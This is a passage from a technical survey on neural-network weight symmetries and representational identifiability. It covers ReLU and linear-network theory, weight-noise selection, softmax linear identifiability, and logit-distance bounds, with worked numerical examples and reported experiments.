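For some simpler networks, there is a complete classification of the weight settings that compute the same function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) traces the subject back to Héctor Sussmann's 1992 work on networks with S-shaped activation functions such as tanh. If a tanh network with one hidden layer has no redundant units, its function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips. With ten hidden units, 2¹⁰ × 10! = 3,715,891,200 weight settings compute the same function, but the weights can't vary continuously without changing it. Across these settings, each unit's activations differ only in sign and in the unit's position in the layer. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) describes later results that extend this kind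 of uniqueness to a wider class of networks.

ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which are neither reorderings nor rescalings. One source is the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

Reversing the sign inside every ReLU and changing the final constant gives the same function:

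f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

This works because the three expressions inside the ReLUs add up to a constant, −4.

Both networks output −6 on the inputs (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The first network's activations are (0, 0, 0) on both inputs, while the second's change from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1.5, 1.5). Because the first network's activations are identical for the two inputs, even a refitted reader could not recover the difference from them. Rescaling and reordering never cause such a loss, because both are invertible.

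The example depends on a coincidence in the weights. Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, weight settings with only the standard symmetries are dense, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to any setting can produce one. Apart from simple redundancies such as duplicate units, the identity above is the only source of extra symmetries.

In deeper ReLU networks, the second layer can hide part of what the first layer computes. Each first-layer unit switches on at a boundary in the input space, which normally leaves a visible bend in the output. If every second-layer unit is off along that boundary, the bend never reaches the output. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that, for typical weights in certain bottleneck networks with two hidden layers, these hidden boundaries are the only way the first layer can gain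 extra freedom. It also gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function. The paper constructs other networks in which the function of each pair of adjacent layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights, so checking layer by layer can miss a symmetry.

To measure this continuous freedom, Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension of a weight setting, which is roughly the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. The remaining dimensions are redundant. One of their examples is a network with one input, two hidden units, a ReLU at the output and seven parameters. At some settings, the function has two bends, two slopes and a vertical offset that can all vary independently, so the functional dimension is 5 and the two redundant dimensions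 are the two rescalings. At other settings, the output ReLU removes all but one bend and one slope, so the functional dimension is 2 and five dimensions are redundant.

Grillo and Montúfar show that if a ReLU network's input and every hidden layer have at least two units, some open region of weight settings has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling hidden units. The largest possible functional dimension is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. They also find open regions where further continuous redundancy remains, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. Having no surplus units therefore does not guarantee that the weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling. They do not establish which kind of region training reaches.

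### Fixing the outputs only on a dataset

All of these theorems require equal outputs on every possible input. Lanzillotta and Hofmann asked how far the weights can move if the outputs must stay the same only on a given dataset. They looked for "flat oceans", regions of weight settings where the outputs on the dataset are constant or nearly so. These regions must be convex, meaning the straight line between any two settings in a region stays inside it.

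Their main network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and 10 outputs. They trained it on 60,000 images and measured its freedom on a fixed set of 10,000 of them. The network has 67,210 parameters and 384 hidden units, so at the best settings in Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, only 384 dimensions, or 0.6%, would be redundant. The 10,000 images are also enough in principle to leave no more redundancy than that, because they supply 100,000 output values, more than the number of parameters.

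To find the free directions, Lanzillotta and Hofmann temporarily held every ReLU unit in its on or off state for each image. With these states fixed, changing one layer's weights has a linear effect on the output, so linear algebra can find every change that leaves the output the same. They then measured how far they could move the real network's weights in those directions before its outputs changed.

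The simplest free edits change weights only in directions that a layer's inputs never use. For example, if two inputs to a layer are always equal, raising a unit's weight on one and lowering its weight on the other by the same amount leaves the unit's output unchanged. Once the network had reached high accuracy, these edits made up only 0–7% of the parameter dimensions in the second and third hidden layers, while all the free edits together made up 16–64%.

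Most of the additional freedom in the second layer comes from units that are off for many images. A unit's incoming weights can change in ways that affect only those images, and if the unit stays off for them, every activation on the dataset stays the same. These edits make up nearly all of a component that accounts for 76–91% of the free directions in the second layer and 32–64% in the third. The simplest edits also leave the activations unchanged, and they account for at most 15% of the third layer's free directions in the main network. Almost all of the remaining free directions change the activations, but in ways that have no effect on later layers.

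Counting the free directions in the weights therefore overstates how much the representation can vary, and by more in some layers than in others. At most about a quarter of the free directions in the second layer change the activations on these images, while in the third layer the share can be more than half.

In networks with 64 units per layer, the median distance the weights could move was about 300 times as great in the free directions as in random ones. The freedom also extends beyond the chosen images. Late in training, doubling the dataset with new images preserved 93.8–99.0% of the free directions in the hidden layers.

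Freedom increased with width and decreased with depth. Late in training, the free share of the second layer's parameters rose from 6.7% in networks with 32 units per layer to 87.9% in networks with 256. With 128 units per layer, it fell from 79.9% in networks with two hidden layers to zero in networks with five. The width result fits the argument that surplus parameters create freedom, but the depth result shows that larger networks are not always freer. These percentages are for ReLU networks. With GELU, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no exact freedom in these measurements, although approximate freedom was similarly large. They did not measure the attention layers of a language model.

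### Which changes a reader could notice

The effect of a symmetry on a reader depends on where the reader takes its input.

| Change to the weights | Where it works | What changes inside |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units or heads | Feed-forward and attention layers | Only the labels of units or heads |
| Rescaling units | ReLU and gated layers | The size of unit activations |
| Flipping signs | tanh layers | The sign of unit activations |
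| Hidden ReLU symmetries | Particular weight settings | Unit activations, including which inputs switch a unit on |
| Query-key change of basis | Attention heads, with less freedom under rotary encoding | Queries and keys inside the head |
| Value-output change of basis | Attention heads | Values inside the head |
| Rotation of the residual stream | Models with RMSNorm | Every coordinate of the stream, but not lengths or inner products |
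| Common shift of all coordinates | Models with LayerNorm | The residual stream, along one direction |
| Edits in unused directions or to switched-off units | A fixed dataset | Nothing on that dataset |
| Edits that later layers ignore | A fixed dataset | The layer's activations on that dataset |

The number of free dimensions is a poor guide to how much a probe is affected. Changing the weights along the 1,179,648 free dimensions inside GPT-2 small's attention heads doesn't affect a probe that reads the residual stream, because each head still writes the same vector to the stream. Changes along the 46,104 dimensions of common shifts do alter that probe's input, and they also alter a linear probe's output unless the probe's weights sum to zero. In a model with RMSNorm, a single rotation can change every coordinate the probe reads in every layer.

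## What an exactly solved network shows about its hidden layer

For most networks, the known symmetries give only a lower bound on representational freedom. But Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all pairs of weight matrices that fit a dataset as well as possible in a linear network with one hidden layer. They then worked out which of these pairs tolerate noise.

The network computes y = W₂W₁x, where the input x is now a column vector and the hidden activations are h = W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would have no hidden layer to study. Because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations from h to Qh but leaves the output the same. Q can stretch and shear the activations as well as rotate them.

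### A two-unit example

Let W₁ and W₂ both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the output equals the input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Now let Q be the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −3) and (0, 1).

After the change, the first input still has the activation (1, 0), but the second has (3, 1). The cosine between them is 3/√10, or about 0.95, so the two activations now point in nearly the same direction. The new output weights turn (3, 1) back into (3 − 3, 1) = (0, 1), and the network still returns every input unchanged.

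Suppose a fixed reader detects the first input by checking whether the first hidden coordinate is above 0.5. It responds only to the first input before the change, but to both inputs afterwards. A refitted reader could still separate the two inputs by subtracting three times the second coordinate from the first.

Other choices of Q can give these two inputs any similarity matrix that two linearly independent vectors can have. If a network has d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs and computes an invertible function, Q has d² free entries. Rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 of these dimensions and don't change the similarity matrix, while the other d(d + 1)/2 do. With 1,000 hidden units, 499,500 dimensions are rotations and 500,500 change the similarity matrix.

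### Relevant, irrelevant and unobserved inputs

Most datasets leave more freedom than this, because the best fit does not use every input direction. Suppose a network has three inputs and one output, and is trained on two examples, (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1, 0) with target 0. Braun and colleagues call the first input direction relevant, because the target depends on it. The second is irrelevant, because it varies in the data but the best fit does not use it. The third is unobserved, because it is zero in every example.

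With two hidden units, the first example could have the activation (1, 0) and the second (5, 1). Output weights of 1 and −5 then give the target outputs, 1 for the first example and 5 − 5 = 0 for the second. The hidden layer can therefore respond more strongly to the irrelevant input than to the relevant one, as long as the output weights can cancel the response. They could not do so if the second example's activation were (5, 0), because any output weights that turn (1, 0) into 1 also turn (5, 0) into 5. The weights from the third input can take any values without affecting either example.

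Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what the weights minimize besides the training error. In this table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Type of solution | What else it minimizes | Similarity matrix on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly any |
| Least-squares | The size of the product W₂W₁ | Nearly any |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂ | Only one |
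| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus the size of W₂ | Only one |

The activations (1, 0) and (5, 1) are possible in the first two types. In both minimum-norm types, however, the second example's activation must be zero and the first example's must have length 1, so only the direction of the first is free. In general, either minimum-norm condition fixes the hidden layer up to rotations and reflections.

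The four types do not form a nested sequence. All four are general solutions, and every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution. A minimum representation-norm solution may not be a least-squares solution, because its weights from unobserved inputs remain free and can affect the output on new data.

Braun and colleagues call a representation "task-specific" if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and "task-agnostic" if the matrix also depends on which of the possible weights the network has. Their example has 16 items in a hierarchy of categories. Each item has a random input vector, and 31 outputs indicate which categories it belongs to. In one general solution, the hidden activations form a picture of an elephant, and their similarity matrix is unrelated to the hierarchy. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the individual activations look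 random, but items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar activations. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarity matrix also depends on the similarities between the input vectors.

Another simulation followed networks as their weights drifted among equally good solutions. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon became inaccurate, although the networks' outputs on the training data stayed the same. Braun and colleagues relate this to representational drift in neuroscience, where the brain activity that accompanies a stable behavior changes over time. Their result shows that such drift does not necessarily mean the underlying function has changed.

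### Why only noise in the weights removes the freedom

Neither low error on new data nor tolerance to input noise forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Independent random errors in the input coordinates, each with mean zero and variance σ², add σ²‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected squared error of the output, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Minimizing this selects the least-squares solutions, which still allow nearly any similarity matrix. In the two-unit example, the original network and the sheared one have the same product, so they are equally sensitive to input noise.

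Noise in the weights has a different effect. Let E₁ and E₂ be independent random errors in the two weight matrices, with mean zero. The output becomes

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂h + E₂E₁x.

In the expected squared error, the cross terms average to zero. As with the single ReLU unit earlier, the outgoing weights multiply the errors in the first layer and the activations multiply those in the second. The second term on the right therefore contributes in proportion to ‖W₂‖², and the third in proportion to ‖h‖². The contribution of the last term does not depend on the weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over P training examples is

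(‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P,

where H is the table of hidden activations and c is the same for all solutions of a given width. This is exactly the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimize. Changing the relative strength of the noise in the two layers only multiplies the best similarity matrix by a constant.

In the original two-unit network, ‖H‖² and ‖W₂‖² are both 2, for a total of 4. In the sheared network, both are 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, for a total of 22. To see why 4 is the minimum, note that any invertible Q stretches two perpendicular directions by some positive factors s₁ and s₂, and that its inverse undoes the stretching. The total is therefore

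s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂².

Each factor contributes at least 2, and exactly 2 only when the factor equals 1. A matrix whose factors all equal 1 is a rotation or reflection, so the hidden activations of the two inputs must stay orthogonal and have length 1.

Modest departures from this optimum raise the total only slightly. The smallest total that allows a cosine of c between the two activations is 4/√(1 − c²). A cosine of 0.5 raises the minimum by about 15%, to 4.62, while a cosine of 0.95 roughly triples it, to 12.8. A range of similarity matrices remains acceptable unless the noise is strong or the network has to be very close to the optimum.

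A fixed reader can fail even at the optimum. Rotating the hidden layer by 90 degrees changes the two activations to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The similarity matrix and the noise total stay the same, but the reader that checks the first coordinate no longer detects the first input. Tolerance to weight noise therefore makes the similarity matrix predictable but does not determine the coordinates that a reader depends on.

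Braun and colleagues also analyze both kinds of noise together. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two minimum-norm types coincide and give the lowest expected loss. For other inputs, the two kinds of noise interact, and the best solution depends on the inputs' statistics.

### Elephants in a ReLU network

To test a nonlinear network, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU classifier with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST's handwritten digits. They then optimized its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, viewed as a table, resembled a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted label to stay the same for all 50,000 training images.

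This experiment preserved the labels, not the exact output values, so the network had more freedom than in the linear theorems. The picture also covered only as many images as there were hidden units, and a layer with at least as many units as inputs can have almost any activations and still produce the required outputs. The elephants therefore show how far an optimizer can reshape part of a trained network's representation, but they don't show that it could do the same for all 50,000 images at once.

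Braun and colleagues also took networks trained from eight random starting points and made four changes that preserve the outputs exactly. They then measured the error on test images while adding noise to the inputs or to the weights.

| Change | Effect on the hidden activations for the training images | Noise that raises the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling units | Changes their size | Weight noise |
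| Adding units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | Adds new activations | Weight noise |
| Duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights | Repeats activations | Weight noise, but less strongly |
| Changing weights from unobserved input directions | None | Input noise |

The results match the linear theory. The three changes that alter the representation make the network more sensitive to weight noise, and the change that leaves the representation unchanged makes it more sensitive to input noise. An added unit with zero outgoing weights has no effect until noise makes those weights nonzero, and then its random activation reaches the output. Duplicated units do less harm because their errors are independent and partly average out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raises the test error, so test accuracy alone would not reveal them.

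### Does training supply the missing pressure?

Training can favor solutions that tolerate weight noise even when no one adds noise to the weights, so this tolerance can matter for deployed networks, which normally run with fixed weights. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning the identity*, using a linear network that learns to return its input, the same function as in the two-unit example. Their training targets contained random errors, which kept the gradients from vanishing even after the network had learned the right function.

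When a training example has an error, the gradient for W₂ is proportional to the hidden activations, and the gradient for W₁ is proportional to the error passed back through W₂. The average squared gradient therefore depends on ‖H‖² and ‖W₂‖², which also determine sensitivity to weight noise. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the target noise is equally strong in every output, the average squared gradient is proportional to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², so it is 22/4 = 5.5 times as large for the sheared network as for the original. Because SGD approximately penalizes large gradients, it should drift away from the sheared solution.

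Arditi and colleagues trained 16-dimensional networks from 16 random starting points and found that SGD did produce nearly orthogonal first layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, as transformer blocks do, so a layer with zero weights passes its input through unchanged. Weight decay kept the networks close to this solution, which also removed most of the freedom to rotate. In this simple case, a reader fitted to one network should therefore work fairly well on another.

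Unequal noise in the targets changes the representation. The first layer then stretches each input direction by the fourth root of the noise variance of the corresponding output. If one output has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer stretches its direction twice as much. Two networks can therefore compute the same function on the same inputs and still have different similarity matrices, because they learned from targets with different noise. In deeper linear networks, this effect appears only in the first and last layers. Arditi and colleagues do not prove that SGD always reaches the predicted solutions, but their trained networks match the predictions closely.

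The starting weights also affect the hidden representation. Ziyin and Chuang point out that if training takes infinitely small steps without weight decay or random batches, the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ never changes. This matrix is close to zero when the starting weights are small, and exactly zero in every minimum weight-norm solution. Small starting weights thus lead toward task-specific representations, while large ones can leave a permanent imbalance like the one in the sheared network. Braun and colleagues started their MNIST networks from small weights for this reason, so the task-specific representations they found before altering the networks may not be typical of networks with other starting weights.

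### How far the result carries

Some of the argument extends to deep ReLU networks. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) analyze the approximate loss that SGD minimizes, which includes the gradient penalty. They prove that at any local minimum of this loss, without weight decay, each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal average squared gradients. Rescaling a unit upsets this balance, so the penalty fixes the scale of each unit whose gradients are nonzero. The penalty does not fix rotations in the same way, but Ziyin and colleagues note that optimizers such as Adam, which use different step sizes for different weights, generally break rotational symmetries as well.

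Weight decay also narrows the choice. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves, under certain conditions, that as the penalty on weight size shrinks to zero, the best solutions to the penalized problem approach weights with the smallest norm among those that compute an optimal function. Training may not reach these best solutions.

As described earlier, Theiss and colleagues showed that minimizing the weight norm can restore a unique similarity matrix for a given function in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. But a task may allow several functions. They trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, where the four inputs are the possible pairs of bits and the answer is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. Gradient descent found six main solutions in two families, which both gave the right answers on those four inputs but computed different functions on other inputs. The similarity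 matrices of the two families were nearly uncorrelated, and minimizing the norm does not make them agree.

Without such a minimum-norm rule, more width gives more freedom. Theiss and colleagues hold a network's function fixed and ask what correlations its similarity matrix can have with an arbitrary reference matrix. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the range of possible correlations grows with width until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. For P inputs in general position, with at least P − 1 input coordinates, these limits are −1 and 1. Adding P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units to the smallest equivalent network is enough to reach them, which is 4,949 extra units for 100 inputs and 499,499 for 1,000. Fewer units may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee the full range of correlations over a large dataset at ordinary layer widths.

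In transformers, the linear result applies most directly to the values inside attention heads, which allow any invertible change of basis, including the shear from the two-unit example. The theorems about the four solution types do not apply directly because they assume a hidden layer at least as wide as the input or the output, and a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 value coordinates between 768 inputs and 768 outputs. The known symmetries do not allow an arbitrary shear of the residual stream.

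### What malleability and conditional freedom gain

These results prove that behavior alone can leave a hidden layer's similarity matrix almost unconstrained, even in a network that fits its data perfectly and does well on new data. This supports the malleability view and weakens the contravariance argument for convergence. Theiss and colleagues respond to that argument by noting that developers usually make models larger as tasks become more complex, and the extra width can restore the freedom that the harder task removes.

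The exactly solved network gives the conditional freedom view a way to calculate how much an unusual representation increases sensitivity to weight noise, and evidence that SGD can avoid this increase without an explicit objective to do so. The added sensitivity is a reason to expect certain representations after training, but it doesn't prevent anyone from changing them later. Applying the shear to a trained network would make it 5.5 times as sensitive to weight noise, but its outputs would stay exactly the same as long as nothing disturbed the weights.

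## When equal outputs force equal final layers

Behavior left the hidden layer's similarity matrix almost free in the linear network, but it constrains the last layer before the output much more tightly. In most classifiers and language models, one simple operation turns that layer's activations into probabilities. If two such networks give equal probabilities, their final activations can usually differ only by an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) for a large family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their result is the strongest theorem supporting the convergence view.

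### The softmax model and the diversity condition

Let h(x) be a network's final activations for the input x, a vector of M numbers. The network also has a learned vector v_y of the same length for every label y, where a label can be an image class or a possible next token. The inner product h(x)·v_y is the label's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(h(x)·v_y) / Σ exp(h(x)·v_k), where the sum runs over all labels k.

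The layers that compute h(x) can have any architecture, and the two networks in the theorem can have different ones. They need only the same labels and the same M.

Adding one fixed vector to every v_y shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. As *Complete or Sparse* (2026) points out, only the differences between label vectors matter. The theorem's main assumption, called the diversity condition, therefore requires the differences v_y − v_0 to span all M dimensions, where label 0 is any label chosen as a reference. The activations h(x) must also span all M dimensions.

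### The proof

Suppose two networks give the same probabilities for every input. The first has activations h and label vectors v and meets the diversity condition. The second has activations h′ and label vectors v′.

The probabilities of label y and label 0 have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y|x) / p(0|x)] = (v_y − v_0)·h(x).

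The left side is the same for both networks, so

(v_y − v_0)·h(x) = (v′_y − v′_0)·h′(x).

This gives one linear equation per label. Choose M labels whose differences from label 0 are linearly independent in the first network, and stack those differences as the rows of an M × M matrix D. Stack the second network's differences for the same labels as D′. Then D h(x) = D′ h′(x) for every input. The rows of D are independent, so D has an inverse, and

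h(x) = A h′(x), with A = D⁻¹D′.

A depends only on the label vectors, so the same A works for every input. A is also invertible, because the vectors h(x) span all M dimensions and a lower-rank matrix could not produce them.

Each step handles one input at a time, so if the probabilities are equal only on a dataset, the equation still holds for the inputs in that dataset. It is informative only if the dataset has more than M inputs, since otherwise an invertible linear map connects any two full-rank representations.

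### What the theorem leaves free

Let M be 2 and three labels have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An input with activations (2, 1) has logits 0, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The shear from the two-unit example, whose rows are (1, 3) and (0, 1), changes the activations to (5, 1). If the label vectors become (0, 0), (1, −3) and (0, 1), the logits are still 0, 5 − 3 = 2 and 1.

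If two networks give equal probabilities, a linear probe can therefore recover the same information from the final activations of either, even though the lengths of those activations, the angles between them and their coordinates may differ. A probe with weights w computes w·h(x) on the first network, and a probe with weights Aᵀw computes the same number on the second, so refitting can restore every decision of the original probe.

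### Large vocabularies, and what happens without them

The diversity condition requires at least M + 1 labels, which language models easily have. GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens and only 768 to 1,600 final activations, depending on the version. Roeder and colleagues argue that with enough labels and random starting weights, the label vectors span the space with probability one.

Image classifiers often have too few labels for equal outputs to force equal final layers. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 512 final activations. With ten classes, there are only nine independent differences between label vectors, so the probabilities constrain at most nine dimensions of the activations and leave at least 503 free.

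Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) worked out in *All or None* what equal probabilities imply without the diversity condition. Only part of the final activations affects the logits. Two networks with equal probabilities must still agree on that part up to an invertible linear map, and the part has the same dimension in both even if their final layers have different widths. The rest of the activations can differ in any way.

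For example, suppose a network has two final activations and two labels, and the label vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the probabilities depend only on the first activation. In one such network, the second activation might record whether a text is in English. In another with the same probabilities, the second activation might always be zero. If the first activation also carries no information about the language, even a refitted probe can't recover that information from the second network.

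Marconato and colleagues prove that if a linear property depends only on the part of the representations that affects the logits, then either every network with the same probabilities has it or none does. They also point out that real language models are more regular than this result requires. In published plots of word vectors, the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Large distortions in the unconstrained part would dominate such plots and hide the pattern, so the researchers infer that the distortions are small in practice, either because the diversity condition holds or because training or architecture leads to orderly solutions.

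### Nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Separately trained networks almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. The pairs that Nielsen and colleagues constructed, introduced at the start, show that the theorem's conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly equal.

In the first network of such a pair, all label vectors have the same length, ρ, and point in different directions. Each input's activation vector is closer in direction to its own label's vector than to any other label's vector, so the activations form one cluster per label. The second network has the same label vectors but assigns them to different labels. Each cluster moves with its label's vector, and every activation vector keeps its length and its angle to its label's vector.

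A small example with four labels in two dimensions shows why this works. In the first network, the vectors for cat, dog, car and ship point east, north, west and south, and each input's activation is a vector of length 1 in its label's direction. The second network swaps the directions for dog and car. No linear map takes the first network's activations to the second's. Such a map would have to leave east and south unchanged, because cat and ship stay where they are, and a linear map that does so leaves every vector unchanged. But dog moves from north to west.

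With ρ = 10, a cat image in the first network has a logit of 10 for cat, 0 for dog and ship, and −10 for car. The second network swaps the logits for dog and car. Both networks give cat a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005, compared with 0.13 for ρ = 3. The networks still disagree about the wrong labels: the first gives dog about 22,000 times the probability of car, and the second does the reverse. The divergence is small because KL weights each disagreement by the label's probability, and the wrong labels have tiny probabilities.

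Nielsen and colleagues measured the same effect in their own pairs. The mean canonical correlation in this table is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the final activations and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Length of label vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
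| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The correlation is 0.5 in the four-label version because the direction that separates cat and ship from dog and car still matches perfectly, while the perpendicular direction doesn't match at all.

The same construction shows that if every training input has a single correct label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss while their final activations remain far from any linear relation.

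### Distances that do control the final layer

KL divergence fails because it gives almost no weight to unlikely labels, so Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that gives them full weight. For each label, it compares how the two networks' log-probabilities vary from input to input, after rescaling each network's values by their own spread. For each input in a chosen set, it similarly compares how they vary from label to label. The distance is the largest of these discrepancies, apart from two terms with very small weight that compare the spreads themselves. In the constructed pairs, it stays at about 1.32 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

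They prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the two networks' final activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of final activations in each network. The measure stays the same if either network is replaced by a linearly equivalent one. It ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for networks with two final activations and about 0.00065 for GPT-2 small, which has 768.

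Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler distance that also works. They shift each input's logits to have a mean of zero and take the root mean square distance d between the two networks' logit vectors. The mean canonical correlation is then at least

1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the logits in the least variable of the M directions that they span. In the four-label version, d rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, although the KL divergence falls.

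A small KL divergence does limit d if no label's probability ever drops below some floor τ, but the limit is weak. The inequality is

d² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

### What trained networks do

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for rearranged clusters in trained networks, rather than ones constructed by hand. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and gave them only two final activations so that the clusters would be visible. The truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one network, and between automobile and horse in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

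However, their outputs were not close. The KL divergence was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, higher than in any row of the table. A value of 1.13 means that the labels one network predicts get, on a geometric average, about a third as much probability from the other. The pair shows that equally good networks can arrange their final layers differently, but not that networks with nearly the same behavior can. The 2Mε bound is also useless here, because the new distance between the networks was about 1.55, which gives a bound of 2 × 2 × 1.55 = 6.2 for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

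The narrow final layer may exaggerate the effect. In two dimensions, the ten clusters have to lie around a circle, so each has only two neighbors. In nine dimensions, all ten could be equally far apart, and swapping two of them would be a reflection, which is a linear map. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions in their final layer, so their token clusters can't all be equally far apart.

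Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic task, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and always two final activations, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. As width increased, the distance between output distributions and the dissimilarity between final activations both fell, and both varied less between training runs. Roeder and colleagues had found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with networks trained to match the top half of an image to its bottom half. The final activations of separately trained networks became more linearly related as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 8,192 units, and as the dataset grew.

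Theiss and colleagues' finding that extra width allows more freedom is consistent with this, because it concerns which networks could exist rather than which ones training produces.

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared two Pythia language models with 160 million parameters, trained independently on the same data. After the best linear map, the average distance between matching activations was 13% of the representation's diameter, compared with 22% when the map could only reorder coordinates. They call the linear alignment excellent, but the diameter is the largest distance between any two activations, so an average error of 13% leaves a good deal unexplained.

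Information loss is clearest in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as crest color. They trained the teacher so that both the class and the attribute could be read linearly from its ten final activations. They then trained some students to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher's class probabilities, and others to match its logits.

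| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear classifier on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logits | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Random guessing would get an attribute right about 3% of the time, so the first kind of student had lost almost all linearly readable information about the attributes, even though it predicted classes slightly better than the teacher. A probe for crest color would therefore fail on this student even if it were refitted.

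However, this result doesn't isolate the effect of near-equality. The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize KL divergence, so the KL-trained students matched the teacher less closely by both measures. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models.

### Earlier layers

Latent monitors often read earlier layers, as the cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues does.

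The proof works because the logits are just dot products of h(x) with the label vectors. Several nonlinear blocks usually separate a middle layer from the logits. If those blocks are invertible, one network's middle activations are a function of the other's, but that function may be nonlinear, so a refitted linear probe can fail. If they aren't invertible, one network may keep differences between inputs that the other discards, as in the hidden ReLU symmetry.

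Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final activations correlated much more strongly between models than the activations of three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem, although the models differ in width and do not have equal outputs.

In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues still described the theory of earlier layers as an open problem. Nelson and colleagues have since proved a conditional result. They assume that the layers after the chosen one are smooth, never send two different activation vectors to the same output, and stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. They also assume that the activations fill a convex region. If two such networks have identical outputs, their activations at the chosen layer agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

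c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on the number of dimensions. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is zero and so is the error.

In their experiments with small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, two separately trained networks matched better the closer their later layers came to preserving distances, as predicted. But the bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the permitted error is smaller than the region's diameter only if L is below about 0.0014, and c is no smaller in higher dimensions. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test in real networks. Strictly speaking, language models also violate the convexity assumption, because text is discrete and their activations form separate points.

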